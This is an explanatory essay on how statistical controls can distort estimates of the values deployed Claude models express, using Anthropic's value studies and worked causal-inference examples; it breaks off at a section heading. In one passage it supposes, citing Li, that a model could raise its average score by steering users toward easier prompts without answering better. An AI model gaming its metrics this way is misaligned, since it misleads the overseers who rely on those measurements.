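# When statistical controls distort estimates of the values a deployed AI model expresses

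## How expressed values are measured in real conversations, and what controlling for something does

Companies that run AI chatbots have begun to measure which values their models express in everyday use. When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a new job, no single answer is right, and any reply will give some considerations, such as financial security or personal growth, more weight than others. An expressed value is a normative consideration of this kind, such as "warmth" or "accuracy", that a labeller finds stated or shown in the model's replies. A labeller who marks a reply as "warm" is describing the text, not making a claim about the model's inner states.

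Comparing two models on this measure is hard because users choose which model they talk to and bring different tasks to different ones. If people ask one model for help with breakups and another for help with spreadsheets, the first will look warmer even if both would answer any given message in the same way. The standard remedy is to control for the difference in use, which means comparing conversations that are alike in task, topic or whatever else might matter. This is difficult with conversations because the model writes half of each one, and much of what the user writes is a reaction to the model.

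*Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the values that three versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) expressed in about 310,000 real conversations. To measure the models rather than their users, the researchers controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. Task and topic roughly describe what the user came for. User values, which a labeller identifies from the user's own messages, are different because a user may express one in a tenth message, after reading nine replies from the model.

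### From conversations to labels

The method goes back to a study that Anthropic first released in April 2025. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people on Claude's free and Pro plans had in one week of February 2025, about nine in ten of them with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Plenty of conversations leave no room for values: someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants a number. So the team had a language model sort the conversations by whether the reply rested mainly on facts or took significant interpretation, and kept the interpretive ones. That left 308,210, or 44% of the sample. Human reviewers who checked some of these decisions found 94% of them correct. (Because the filter depends on the model's replies, it can itself bias a comparison between models.)

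The team then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label each conversation with the values the assistant showed, using short phrases such as "intellectual curiosity". The assistant could show a value through its choices as well as by stating it. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role shows "personal agency", and one that suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to build new skills shows "professional growth", even if the reply never uses those words.

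The labeller followed a stricter rule for users. To protect privacy, it recorded only values that they stated outright. A user who writes that a family reunion should strengthen family bonds gets the label "family bonds". If the same user weighs a nice resort against a modest campground, the labeller does not infer a concern for relatives with less money. As a result, it found no user values in 54.9% of conversations, whereas it found AI values in all but 1.4%, with an average of four per conversation. A missing user value can mean that no particular value influenced the user, or only that the user did not state it.

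The tool behind the labelling was designed so that staff don't have to read users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is or what the user wants done. The tool then groups similar answers and drops any group too small to be safely anonymous. In a test on synthetic conversations whose topics the team knew, the tool recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

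That figure covers topics only. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original validation did not extend to questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour, and a value label is such a judgement. The evidence for the 2025 value labels comes from a separate check by Huang and colleagues, in which human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. The appendix also warns that a labeller required to give an answer for every conversation will do so even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In its invented example, Claude is asked about a user's attitude to running and might answer that a user who asks for book recommendations probably dislikes it.

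The 2025 labels consisted of 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 user values. A few AI values are common ("helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of the subjective conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%), but three quarters of AI values each occur less than 0.04% of the time.

Huang and colleagues used chi-square tests, which compare how often a value appears in a context with how often it would appear if the two were unrelated. They found that expressed values depend heavily on the task, and also on the user. "Healthy boundaries" clusters in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in talk about the ethics of technology. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude tended to express it too, and when they expressed "deception", it tended to respond with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". Two models with different users could therefore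 express quite different values even if their characters were the same, which is why anyone comparing models would want controls.

### Four axes and three models

For the 2026 study, Anthropic sampled equally from the three models and from the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai, rather than taking a snapshot of traffic. It again kept only conversations with a subjective task. This gave 309,815 conversations, or roughly 5,000 for each of the 60 pairs of model and language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that they date from two weeks in May 2026. Equal sampling already controls for language, so no model can look warmer just because more of its users write in Hindi. However, the Hindi speakers who choose Sonnet may still differ from those who choose Opus.

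Researchers also changed the labels, merging the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Allowing "absent" as an answer partly solves the problem of forced answers. The tool recorded the user's values, the task and the topic in the same way. According to The Decoder, the labeller was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out some remaining bias between languages. A translation test also cannot show whether Sonnet 4.6 recognizes warmth more readily in its own style of reply than in that of Opus.

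Each conversation was now a row of 339 yes-or-no entries, which is still too many to compare one by one. The team therefore applied dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that look for entries which rise and fall together. Replies that are "warm" are often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" and "accurate", so a single line running from warmth to rigor can summarize all of these at once. In the usual form of the technique every value receives a weight, positive toward one end of the line and negative toward the other, and a conversation's position is the sum of the weights of the values present in it. Four such lines, or axes, came out:

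- Deference vs. Caution: accommodating what the person wants, against guarding them from risk and harm.
- Warmth vs. Rigor: encouragement and positive framing, against accuracy and transparency.
- Depth vs. Brevity: nuance and critical thinking, against doing only what the user asked.
- Candor vs. Execution: honesty about uncertainty, against a polished and confident result.

A small number of values account for most of each axis, and between roughly 250 and 280 of the 339 contribute less than the average. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that depth and brevity could appear together in one conversation, as could candor and execution.

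To compare the models, Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations along each axis and expressed the result in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. The models' averages on the first three axes were as follows.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | deference, 0.14 | deference, 0.09 | caution, 0.24 |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | warmth, 0.17 | rigor, 0.10 | rigor |
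| Depth vs. Brevity | brevity, 0.14 | brevity, 0.08 | depth, 0.23 |

On the remaining axis, Opus 4.7 leaned toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked and challenged the user's assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, comforted and affirmed, while Opus 4.6 got to the point.

These numbers compare each model with the average of the three, so the table would not change if every Claude model became warmer by the same amount. Since the three models supply equal shares of the sample, their leans on any axis should add up to roughly zero. That puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 toward rigor, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that it leans toward rigor the most.

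The leans are also small, as Anthropic acknowledges. The widest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Deference vs. Caution. If positions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Based on the average of the squared leans, the choice of model accounts for roughly 1.5 to 3% of the variation along each of the three axes.

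The study's headline percentage is a separate matter. The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values, which The Decoder specifies is 15% of the variation left after the controls. This figure measures how well the axes summarize 339 values, not how much variation the models explain.

Small leans can still be real. With about 103,000 conversations per model, chance would typically shift each average by only around 0.003 standard deviations (a little more if the same users appear repeatedly), far less than the smallest lean in the table. A systematic error could still mislead, and more data would not reduce it. The profiles match the models' reputations, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the method tracks something real. The Decoder fairly objects that some of those reputations are Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the match is not an independent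 check.

Anthropic used the same method to compare languages. Claude's replies leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who showed Claude the same business plan could end up with different ideas of how good it was. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter post by a product manager who works on multilingual AI, concludes from the controls that such differences cannot be explained by people asking for different things in different languages. This is the natural reading of "we controlled for", but whether the conclusion follows depends on what controlling does.

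### What a control does

Suppose two models, A and B, have 1,000 conversations each, and people use them for only two tasks, advice after a breakup and feedback on a business plan. The models behave identically, showing warmth in 70% of the breakup conversations and 20% of the business ones. But A's users bring 750 breakups and 250 business plans, and B's users bring the reverse. Model A then shows warmth in 575 of its conversations and B in only 325, a gap of 25 percentage points that comes entirely from the mix of tasks their users bring.

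To control for task is to make the comparison inside each task and then average the results:

adjusted difference = sum over tasks of (share of that task) × (A's average in that task − B's average in that task)

The gap is zero within both the breakup conversations and the business conversations, so the adjusted difference is also zero. "Adjusting for" and "conditioning on" a variable both mean controlling for it. Researchers can do this by sorting conversations into groups, by pairing each conversation of one model with a similar one of the other (matching), or by excluding every conversation that lacks some feature.

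Sorting into groups stops working once the controls pile up. Twenty yes-or-no user values already allow more than a million combinations, over three times the number of conversations in the 2026 study, and most groups would hold one conversation or none. Regression is the general way around this. The analyst writes the outcome as a sum, for instance

warmth = a + b × (model is A) + c × (task is breakup) + d × (user states a wish for honesty) + … + error

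and finds the numbers that fit the data best. The coefficient b is then the estimated difference between the models among conversations with the same task and the same user values. The sum is also an assumption. It lets a breakup conversation stand in for one about a business plan once the analyst has allowed for the usual difference between the two, and if the usual difference does not hold for both models, b will be off.

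You can get the same b in two steps. The first is to predict both the outcome and the choice of model from the controls, and subtract the predictions. The second is to relate what remains of the outcome to what remains of the model choice. The 15% is described as a share of the variation left after the controls, which suggests that Anthropic did something similar, removing what task, topic and user values could predict before measuring how much the axes captured.

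The arithmetic is the same whatever the controls are, so adding any variable to the equation gives a new value of b that looks just as precise. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, complain that most textbooks warn against omitting relevant variables but give no guidance on which variables can do harm when included, so students may conclude that more controls are always better. They call a control bad if it moves the estimate further from the effect the analyst wants. Identifying bad controls requires a view of what causes what, because the data alone don't show which variables they are.

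### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal diagram represents such a view as variables joined by arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Statisticians call this a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Two variables can be statistically associated when a path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. Wherever a path passes through a variable, the arrows form one of three shapes, and the effect of controlling for that variable depends on the shape.

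In a fork, one variable affects two others. Children with bigger feet read better because age affects both (shoe size ← age → reading skill). Among seven-year-olds alone, shoe size predicts little or nothing about reading. Controlling for the common cause is right here because it blocks the path between shoe size and reading skill, and shoe size doesn't affect reading skill. In a comparison of models, a confounder is a common cause that affects both which model a user chooses and the values that model expresses. The user's task is the obvious candidate, since someone who wants comfort may pick a model with a reputation for warmth, and would get warmer replies from any model.

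In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called a mediator, as in rain → wet road → longer braking distance. Controlling for the mediator blocks the path, so among days when the road is equally wet, rain hardly predicts braking distance. But the blocked path here is a real effect, and a driver who concluded from this comparison that rain is harmless would be dangerously wrong. The arithmetic is the same as in the shoes example, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two cases.

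A collider is a variable with two or more causes, so that arrows meet at it: flat battery → car won't start ← empty tank. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery, one in ten has an empty tank, and the two faults are unrelated. Suppose also that nothing else stops a car from starting. Across all cars, knowing about the battery doesn't help in guessing about the tank. But among cars that won't start, any car with a good battery must have an empty tank. If the battery is flat, the chance of an empty tank is only one in ten. Selecting only the cars that won't start has created a strong association between the two faults. Controlling for a collider therefore opens a path that would otherwise stay blocked.

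Cinelli and colleagues combine these cases into one rule. A path carries no association if the analyst controls for a mediator or a common cause along it, or if it contains a collider and the analyst controls for neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. Consequences of the collider matter because controlling for a consequence of a variable partly controls for the variable itself. For example, a mechanic who looks only at cars on tow trucks has more or less selected cars that won't start. An analyst who wants the whole effect of X on Y has to block every non-causal path and leave the causal ones undisturbed. The rule holds for regression, matching and sample selection, whatever the shape of the equation.

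A single variable can be a mediator on one path and a collider on another. In the standard example, which Cinelli and colleagues take from epidemiology, infants whose mothers smoked die more often than others overall, but less often among infants with low birth weight. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which can be far more dangerous. A small baby whose mother did not smoke must be small for some other reason, often a worse one. Comparing infants of equal birth weight opens the path smoking → birth weight ← birth defects → death, and the spurious association along it can be strong enough to make smoking look protective.

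A user value can play the same causal role as birth weight. Suppose a user asks for reassurance halfway through a conversation. The model's earlier bluntness or a bad week at work, which labellers don't know about, may have prompted the request. The request makes the next reply warmer, and the bad week may also make it warmer through the user's tone. An analyst who compares only conversations with equal requests for reassurance blocks the path model → request → warmth, which is part of the model's effect. The comparison also opens the path model → request ← bad week → warmth, which adds an association between model and warmth that the model didn't cause.

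## Deciding which difference between models to estimate

Whether an analyst should block part of a model's effect in this way depends on what they want to estimate. Controlling for a mediator distorts an estimate of the whole effect, but Cinelli and colleagues point out that it can be the right way to estimate the effect that would remain if someone held the mediator constant.

An analyst therefore has to start by defining the estimand, which is the exact difference the analysis should estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on research methods, asks researchers to state it in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. "How much more often would users encounter warmth if they all talked to model W instead of model R?" meets this requirement, but "the difference in warmth after controlling for user values" doesn't, because it describes a calculation.

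### A worked example

Suppose a company assigns users at random to one of two models, W and R. For each conversation, a labeller records whether the user voiced an emotional value, such as a wish for comfort, and whether the model's replies expressed warmth. The results below are invented.

| | Model W | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Users who voice an emotional value | 60% | 30% |
| Warmth when the user voices no emotional value | 30% | 20% |
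| Warmth when the user voices an emotional value | 70% | 60% |

Here, warmth depends on what the user says, much as Claude's expressed values did in the study by Huang and colleagues. Apart from chance, the gap in the top row must come from the models, because random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start.

Overall, W shows warmth in 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54% of conversations, and R in 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. The difference of 22 percentage points is the total effect of using W rather than R.

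To write this in symbols, let Y be 1 if the replies express warmth and 0 if they don't. Y(W) is the result a user would get with model W, Y(R) is the result the same user would get with R, and E is the average over all users. Then

total effect = E[Y(W)] − E[Y(R)] = 54 − 32 = 22 points

A direct effect leaves out the part that runs through what the user says. Let Z be 1 if the user voices an emotional value and 0 otherwise, and let Y(W, z) be the result with model W if something set Z to the value z. The controlled direct effect sets Z to the same value for everyone:

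controlled direct effect at z = E[Y(W, z)] − E[Y(R, z)]

Each value of z has one such effect. Here both are 10 points, since 30 − 20 = 10 and 70 − 60 = 10.

The natural direct effect instead lets each user say what they would have said to R. The idea goes back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and the name comes from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. If Z(R) is what a user would voice when talking to R, then

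natural direct effect = E[Y(W, Z(R))] − E[Y(R, Z(R))]

The first term combines W's way of replying with R's mix of users, which gives 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%. The natural direct effect is therefore 42 − 32 = 10 points. The natural indirect effect keeps the model at W and changes only what users say:

natural indirect effect = E[Y(W, Z(W))] − E[Y(W, Z(R))] = 54 − 42 = 12 points

So 10 of the 22 points arise because W replies more warmly when users express the same values, and 12 because W's users express emotional values more often.

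Randomly assigning the model is enough to estimate the 22-point difference, but not to split it into direct and indirect effects. Robins and Greenland showed that separating these effects requires special assumptions even when the exposure is randomized, and that adjusting for the intermediate variable can give a biased answer. The split above assumes that nothing unrecorded, such as a bad week at work, affects both what the user says and how warm the replies are.

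### When "the" direct effect is several numbers

The example is also unusually simple, because an emotional value raises the rate of warmth by 40 points with either model. If R showed warmth in only 50% of conversations with an emotional value, instead of 60%, W's lead would be 10 points among users who voice no emotional value and 20 points among those who do. R's overall rate of warmth would fall to 29%, and the total effect would rise to 25 points.

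The natural direct effect is now 13 points if users say what they would say to R, and 16 if they say what they would say to W. The corresponding indirect effects are 12 and 9. Controlling for the user's value in the usual way instead gives 14.5, the average of the two leads weighted by how common each kind of conversation is in the whole sample.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) suggests choosing between the pairs according to the question being asked. Someone who assumes a direct effect and wants to know whether users' reactions add to it should report 13 and 12. Someone who assumes an effect through users' reactions and wants to know whether there is any other effect should report 9 and 16. Someone who assumes neither should report both pairs.

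Vansteelandt's lecture slides, *Mediation analysis*, explain that subtracting a direct effect from the total effect gives an indirect effect if the direct effect is natural, but not if it is controlled. In the altered example, subtracting one or the other controlled direct effect from the total of 25 points leaves 15 or 5 points, and neither is an indirect effect.

Natural effects also have a drawback, because they depend on what a user of W would have said to R in the same conversation, which nobody can observe. Naimi et al. (2014) raise this among other objections, and suggest that controlled direct effects may serve public health questions better. Nguyen and colleagues describe an alternative called an interventional effect. It gives each user a value drawn at random from those that similar users voice to R, instead of the value that user would have voiced to R. A future experiment could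 conceivably do this, and in the original W and R example the interventional effect is again 10 points.

### The difference that makes no causal claim

All of these quantities concern what would happen if something changed. A purely descriptive difference only compares the conversations that took place:

descriptive difference = (average warmth among W's conversations) − (average warmth among R's conversations)

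With random assignment, this difference equals the total effect. Suppose instead that users choose their model and those who want comfort mostly choose W, so that 80% of W's users voice an emotional value, compared with 20% of R's. If the warmth rates for each kind of conversation are still those in the original table, W shows warmth in 62% of conversations and R in 28%. The 34-point gap correctly describes what each model's users get, but R's users can't infer from it what they would get by switching to W.

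Adding controls doesn't turn a description into a causal claim. For example, "Among conversations about breakups, W's replies are warm more often" is still a description, and it can be useful.

### Who needs which difference

Anthropic says its value profiles could help monitor models after release, trace differences back to training choices, and flag behaviour that departs from the company's written standards. A single adjusted number won't serve all of these uses.

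Someone monitoring what users experience needs either the descriptive difference or the total effect. The descriptive difference compares what each model's users get now, while the total effect is what would change if the company replaced R with W. Neither requires controlling for the user's side of the conversation, because users' reactions are part of what happens when a model is released. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. A doctor who wants to know how much the drug helps people with their existing aspirin habits needs the total effect.

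Leaving those reactions out can change which model scores higher. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that help people write emails. Each gives a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model also gives more excellent drafts, which encourages users to try something harder. In the second round, the new model receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the old model receives 10 difficult requests and 80 routine ones. Averaged over both rounds, the new model's success rate is about 81% and the old model's about 87%, although the new model is at least as good at every task.

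Li calls the comparison on shared prompts a common-distribution effect and the comparison on each model's own prompts an induced-distribution effect. In the W and R example, the common-distribution effect is 10 points (using R's mix of users) and the induced-distribution effect is 22. Benchmarks estimate the common-distribution effect and live experiments estimate the induced-distribution effect, however much data they use. Studies that replay recorded conversations also tend to estimate the common-distribution effect. For example, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) defines its effects for the user messages already on record and excludes any later adaptation by users.

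To trace a difference to training, the developer needs both parts of the total effect. To explain the 10 points, it could look for training that made replies to a given message warmer. To explain the 12 points, it could look for habits that lead users to open up, such as asking how they feel. When the developer compares training runs tested on different groups of users, a direct effect is usually the safer measure. Pearl gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages clots, so its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it were to become pregnant. Its direct effect is more stable because it reflects only biology. Similarly, W's total effect depends on how readily its users open up. A controlled direct effect is the more stable choice here because a natural direct effect can still shift with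 the mix of users, as the altered example shows.

To test a model against a written specification, the tester fixes the situation and looks at the reply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes giving twelve models scenarios that force a choice between two values and measuring how much the models disagree. Because every model gets the same scenarios, the measured disagreement comes close to a controlled direct effect. But a difference between models doesn't measure compliance, since two models can break the same rule equally often. The tester also needs each model's own rate, E[Y(W, z)], to compare with the standard. If a specification limits how a model may influence its users, fixed scenarios will miss violations that develop over a conversation.

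### Whether the user's words count as the model's doing

The best case for the direct effect is that users are responsible for what they say. A model that comforts an upset person shouldn't look warmer than its rival just because more upset people talked to it. Courts apply similar reasoning to hiring. In a ruling that Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and all else had been the same. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) gives an example that fits this view, in which a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it, so the rudeness of the finished conversation depends on the person as well as the chatbot.

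That example explains differences between two users of the same chatbot, but not between two large groups that the company randomly assigned to different chatbots. The groups contain about the same number of therapists and trolls, so if one group's conversations are ruder, the chatbots caused the difference, even if users typed the insults.

One reason to estimate the total effect is that a model can draw people into a certain kind of conversation, and its developer can change that. Suppose W and R replied identically to users who voiced the same values, with R's warmth rates of 20% and 60%, but W still led twice as many users to voice emotional values. The direct effect would be zero, so a company that tracked only that effect would report no difference between the models, even though W's users would meet warmth in 44% of conversations and R's in 32%.

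The total effect can also mislead. Li notes that a model can raise its average score by steering users toward easier prompts, without getting better at answering any of them. For warmth, you can't determine from the total effect alone whether a model responds kindly to distress or just encourages people to talk about it.

On balance, a plain claim that one model expresses more warmth than another in use is better read as a claim about the total effect, and a direct effect should be labeled as one. Anthropic's control for user values works for the values users bring to a conversation before the model replies, but less well for values they express later, which the model may have influenced.

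### Why languages are harder to compare than models

A company can randomly assign users to W or R, but it can't randomly assign their native language. To define a total effect of language, one would have to say what a Russian speaker, for example, would have experienced as a native speaker of Hindi. It is unclear whether that person would have the same job, family or business plan.

Nguyen and colleagues face this problem with a different kind of group. Adolescents who belong to a sexual minority tend to report lower well-being than other adolescents. A researcher who calls that gap a causal effect has to accept that it makes sense to ask how the same adolescent would have fared in the majority, which scholars have long debated. The researcher also has to assume that adolescents with matching backgrounds in the two groups would have fared equally well as members of the majority. Nguyen and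 colleagues call this second assumption very strong.

They treat the gap as a description and ask how much it would shrink if minority adolescents were bullied no more than similar adolescents in the majority. The equivalent question here is how much the warmth gap between Hindi and Russian would shrink if Hindi speakers voiced emotional values as often as Russian speakers. Any remaining gap would still be a comparison between groups, not an effect of language. Anthropic's language differences, after controlling for user values, are closest to this remaining gap.

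User values also differ between language communities. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood) compared Claude's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because answers vary widely between cultures, with data from 90 nations. If Hindi and Russian speakers express different values to Claude, some of the difference may have existed before they opened the app, some may reflect what people customarily say in each language, and some may be a reaction to Claude's earlier replies. Controlling for user values removes all three. When models are randomly assigned, by contrast, any difference in user values comes from the models.

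A task can lead someone to choose a particular model, which makes task a confounder when comparing models. Task usually has a different role in comparisons between languages. People rarely choose a language to suit a task, although a bilingual person might switch to English for work. More often, the community someone belongs to influences which tasks they bring. Controlling for task then removes part of the difference between what Hindi and Russian speakers experience, which is one of the things Anthropic says it wants to understand.

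Anthropic summarizes its language results as holding "given the same kind of request", but the labels it controlled for are coarse. Two conversations about business plans can share every label when one plan is sound and the other hopeless, or when one user is polite and the other curt. The labels for user values can also reflect messages sent long after the original request. Anthropic's business-plan example assumes an even closer match, the same plan in both Hindi and Russian, which real conversations will almost never contain.

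Researchers can't assign a person's language, but they can create that situation by translating a message. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) used Google Translate to put 1,623 Arabic prompts into English and Chinese. A scoring model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were to Arabic culture. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese, and all but one of the tested models scored lower outside Arabic. The drop isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may reasonably assume that someone writing in English expects a different answer.

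*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separated the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming the user's country. Naming the country in an English prompt moved all three tested models toward collectivist values, by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. Also writing the prompt in the user's native language moved Claude further in that direction but moved Gemini back. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts and found no statistically significant difference on most cultural dimensions. Changing a prompt's language can change the values in the reply, but the direction and size of the change depend on the model and on what the researchers measure.

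Translation experiments hold a message fixed and estimate a direct effect of its language on the reply. They don't show what Hindi speakers experience, because Hindi speakers may ask for different things than the translated prompts do, or ask in different ways. Anthropic's data come from real speakers, but they support a narrower claim than Anthropic's summary makes, which is that among conversations with similar labels, replies in Hindi lean more toward warmth than replies in Russian. hilaryan concludes that the gap can't be explained by people asking for different things, but that follows only if the labels capture everything relevant about what they asked.

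## Controlling for task when users choose their model

Outside of experiments, people usually choose a model to suit their task, or the product they are using chooses one for them. A raw comparison then mixes differences between models with differences between their users. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a codebase can affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether the fix works. The better assistant may therefore look worse if developers save it for the hard cases.

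### How much tasks differ between models

The mix of tasks can differ greatly between companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's usage, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the usage of DeepSeek's models. A difference in average warmth between these logs would therefore mostly reflect the difference between code and fiction.

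OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers, and counting tokens gives extra weight to coding requests, which often include long files. The mix of tasks would probably look less lopsided if measured by conversations. It can also change quickly. People used xAI's models on OpenRouter overwhelmingly for programming until late November 2025, when roleplay and academic uses grew, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. A team tracking that model's expressed values week by week could have seen them change even if the model had stayed the same.

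The differences are smaller within one company. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, examined how users choose between Anthropic's models. Sonnet was the default, and Opus was more capable and more expensive. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, Opus accounted for 51% of all usage, 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational tasks.

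The gap is wider between individual occupations. Opus handled 34% of software-developer tasks on Claude.ai and 12% of tutoring tasks. Both figures are well below 51%, presumably because they include free accounts, so part of this gap may come from who pays for Claude. Opus use also rises by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a task pays in the US labor market. Among developers who call Claude from their own software, the increase is 2.8 points.

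The product someone uses makes a bigger difference. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus served 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. Pooling all of these would weight the Opus sample toward code and the sample of other models toward chat.

### A 16-point gap between identical models

Huang and colleagues had a labeller record how Claude responded to the user's values in each conversation. The categories range from strong support (enthusiastically reinforcing those values and building on them) to strong resistance (refusing the request or actively promoting opposing values).

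Imagine two models, A and B, that behave identically on this measure. Each shows strong support in 50% of creative-writing conversations and 10% of coding conversations. Creative writing makes up 60% of A's use and 20% of B's, and the rest is coding. Then

A: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The raw gap is 16 points. The gap is zero within both creative writing and coding, so the adjusted difference is also zero, however the analyst weights the tasks.

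With two tasks and identical models, the false gap is simply a product:

gap from task mix = (difference in task shares) × (difference in rates between tasks) = 0.4 × 40 points = 16 points

This helps in judging how much a given amount of self-selection matters. If computing tasks make up 35% of paying Claude.ai users' conversations, as they do of Claude.ai conversations overall, then about 38% of these users' Opus conversations are computing tasks, compared with 32% for the other models. Multiplying that 6-point difference in shares by a 40-point difference in rates gives a false gap of a little over 2 points.

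A false gap of 2 percentage points matters because the differences in Anthropic's July 2026 study are also small. On a yes-or-no label like this one, 2 points is about 0.05 standard deviations, the same as the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on Deference vs. Caution. Using finer task categories could widen the false gap. Anthropic was still right to control for task, because sampling equally from each model and language, as it did, doesn't balance the tasks.

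Controlling for task tends to shrink a gap rather than erase it. Anthropic found in March that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had conversations that Claude judged successful about 5 percentage points more often than newer users did. The gap fell to about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, so part of the apparent advantage of experience came from the tasks that experienced users bring. Further controls, including the user's model and country, brought the estimate back up to about 4 points, so an analyst can't assume that each added control will move the estimate in the same direction.

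### Claude 3 Opus before and after matching

Huang and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Opus with two Sonnet samples, the first of which is their main sample. They compared the models across all subjective conversations and then within two common tasks.

| | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
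| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Opus's overall lead in strong support over the first sample happens to be 16 points, the same as the invented gap above, but matching on task doesn't remove it. In creative writing, the lead grows to 18.5 points, and Opus leads 3.7 Sonnet by 21.5. But in software, Opus shows strong support slightly less often than either Sonnet sample.

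Overall, Opus shows strong resistance about three times as often as the first Sonnet sample and four and a half times as often as 3.7 Sonnet, but in each of the matched tasks it does so less often than either. Including mild resistance doesn't change this pattern. In creative writing, the combined rate is 12.3% for Opus, 17.0% for the first Sonnet sample and 20.4% for 3.7 Sonnet.

Huang and colleagues describe Opus as more "values-laden", meaning, among other things, that it supports and resists users' values more often. They write that these tendencies persist even after controlling for task, but that is too broad a claim about Opus. It is true of strong support in creative writing, but not of strong support in software or of strong resistance in either task. It is also true of some of the values themselves. "Authenticity", for example, accounts for 8.9% in Opus's creative writing and less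 than 3% in either Sonnet sample's, and "helpfulness" is about twice as common in Opus's software conversations.

Nor do these figures show that Opus's lead in resistance came only from its tasks. Opus's overall rate of strong resistance was 9.5%, but its rate was 7.9% in creative-writing conversations and 0.0% in software ones, so the lead must come from the remaining tasks. Creative writing made up 15.3% of Opus's tasks, which means its rate outside the two matched tasks must have been at least 9.8%. The two matched tasks can't show whether Opus resisted requests there that Sonnet would have accepted, or whether its users more often asked for things that any Claude model would refuse. The second explanation is plausible because strong resistance mostly occurred in tasks likely to break Anthropic's usage policy.

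In the support figures, the adjusted difference also depends on how much weight each task gets, because Opus leads the first sample by 18.5 points in creative writing and trails it by 2.3 in software. With equal weights, Opus leads by about 8 points. With nine software conversations for every creative one, the lead disappears. Both results are correct, but for different populations of users, so an analyst should say whose mix of tasks the weights represent. A regression with a single coefficient for the model also combines the two differences, using weights that the analyst may never see.

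### Limits of the matched comparison

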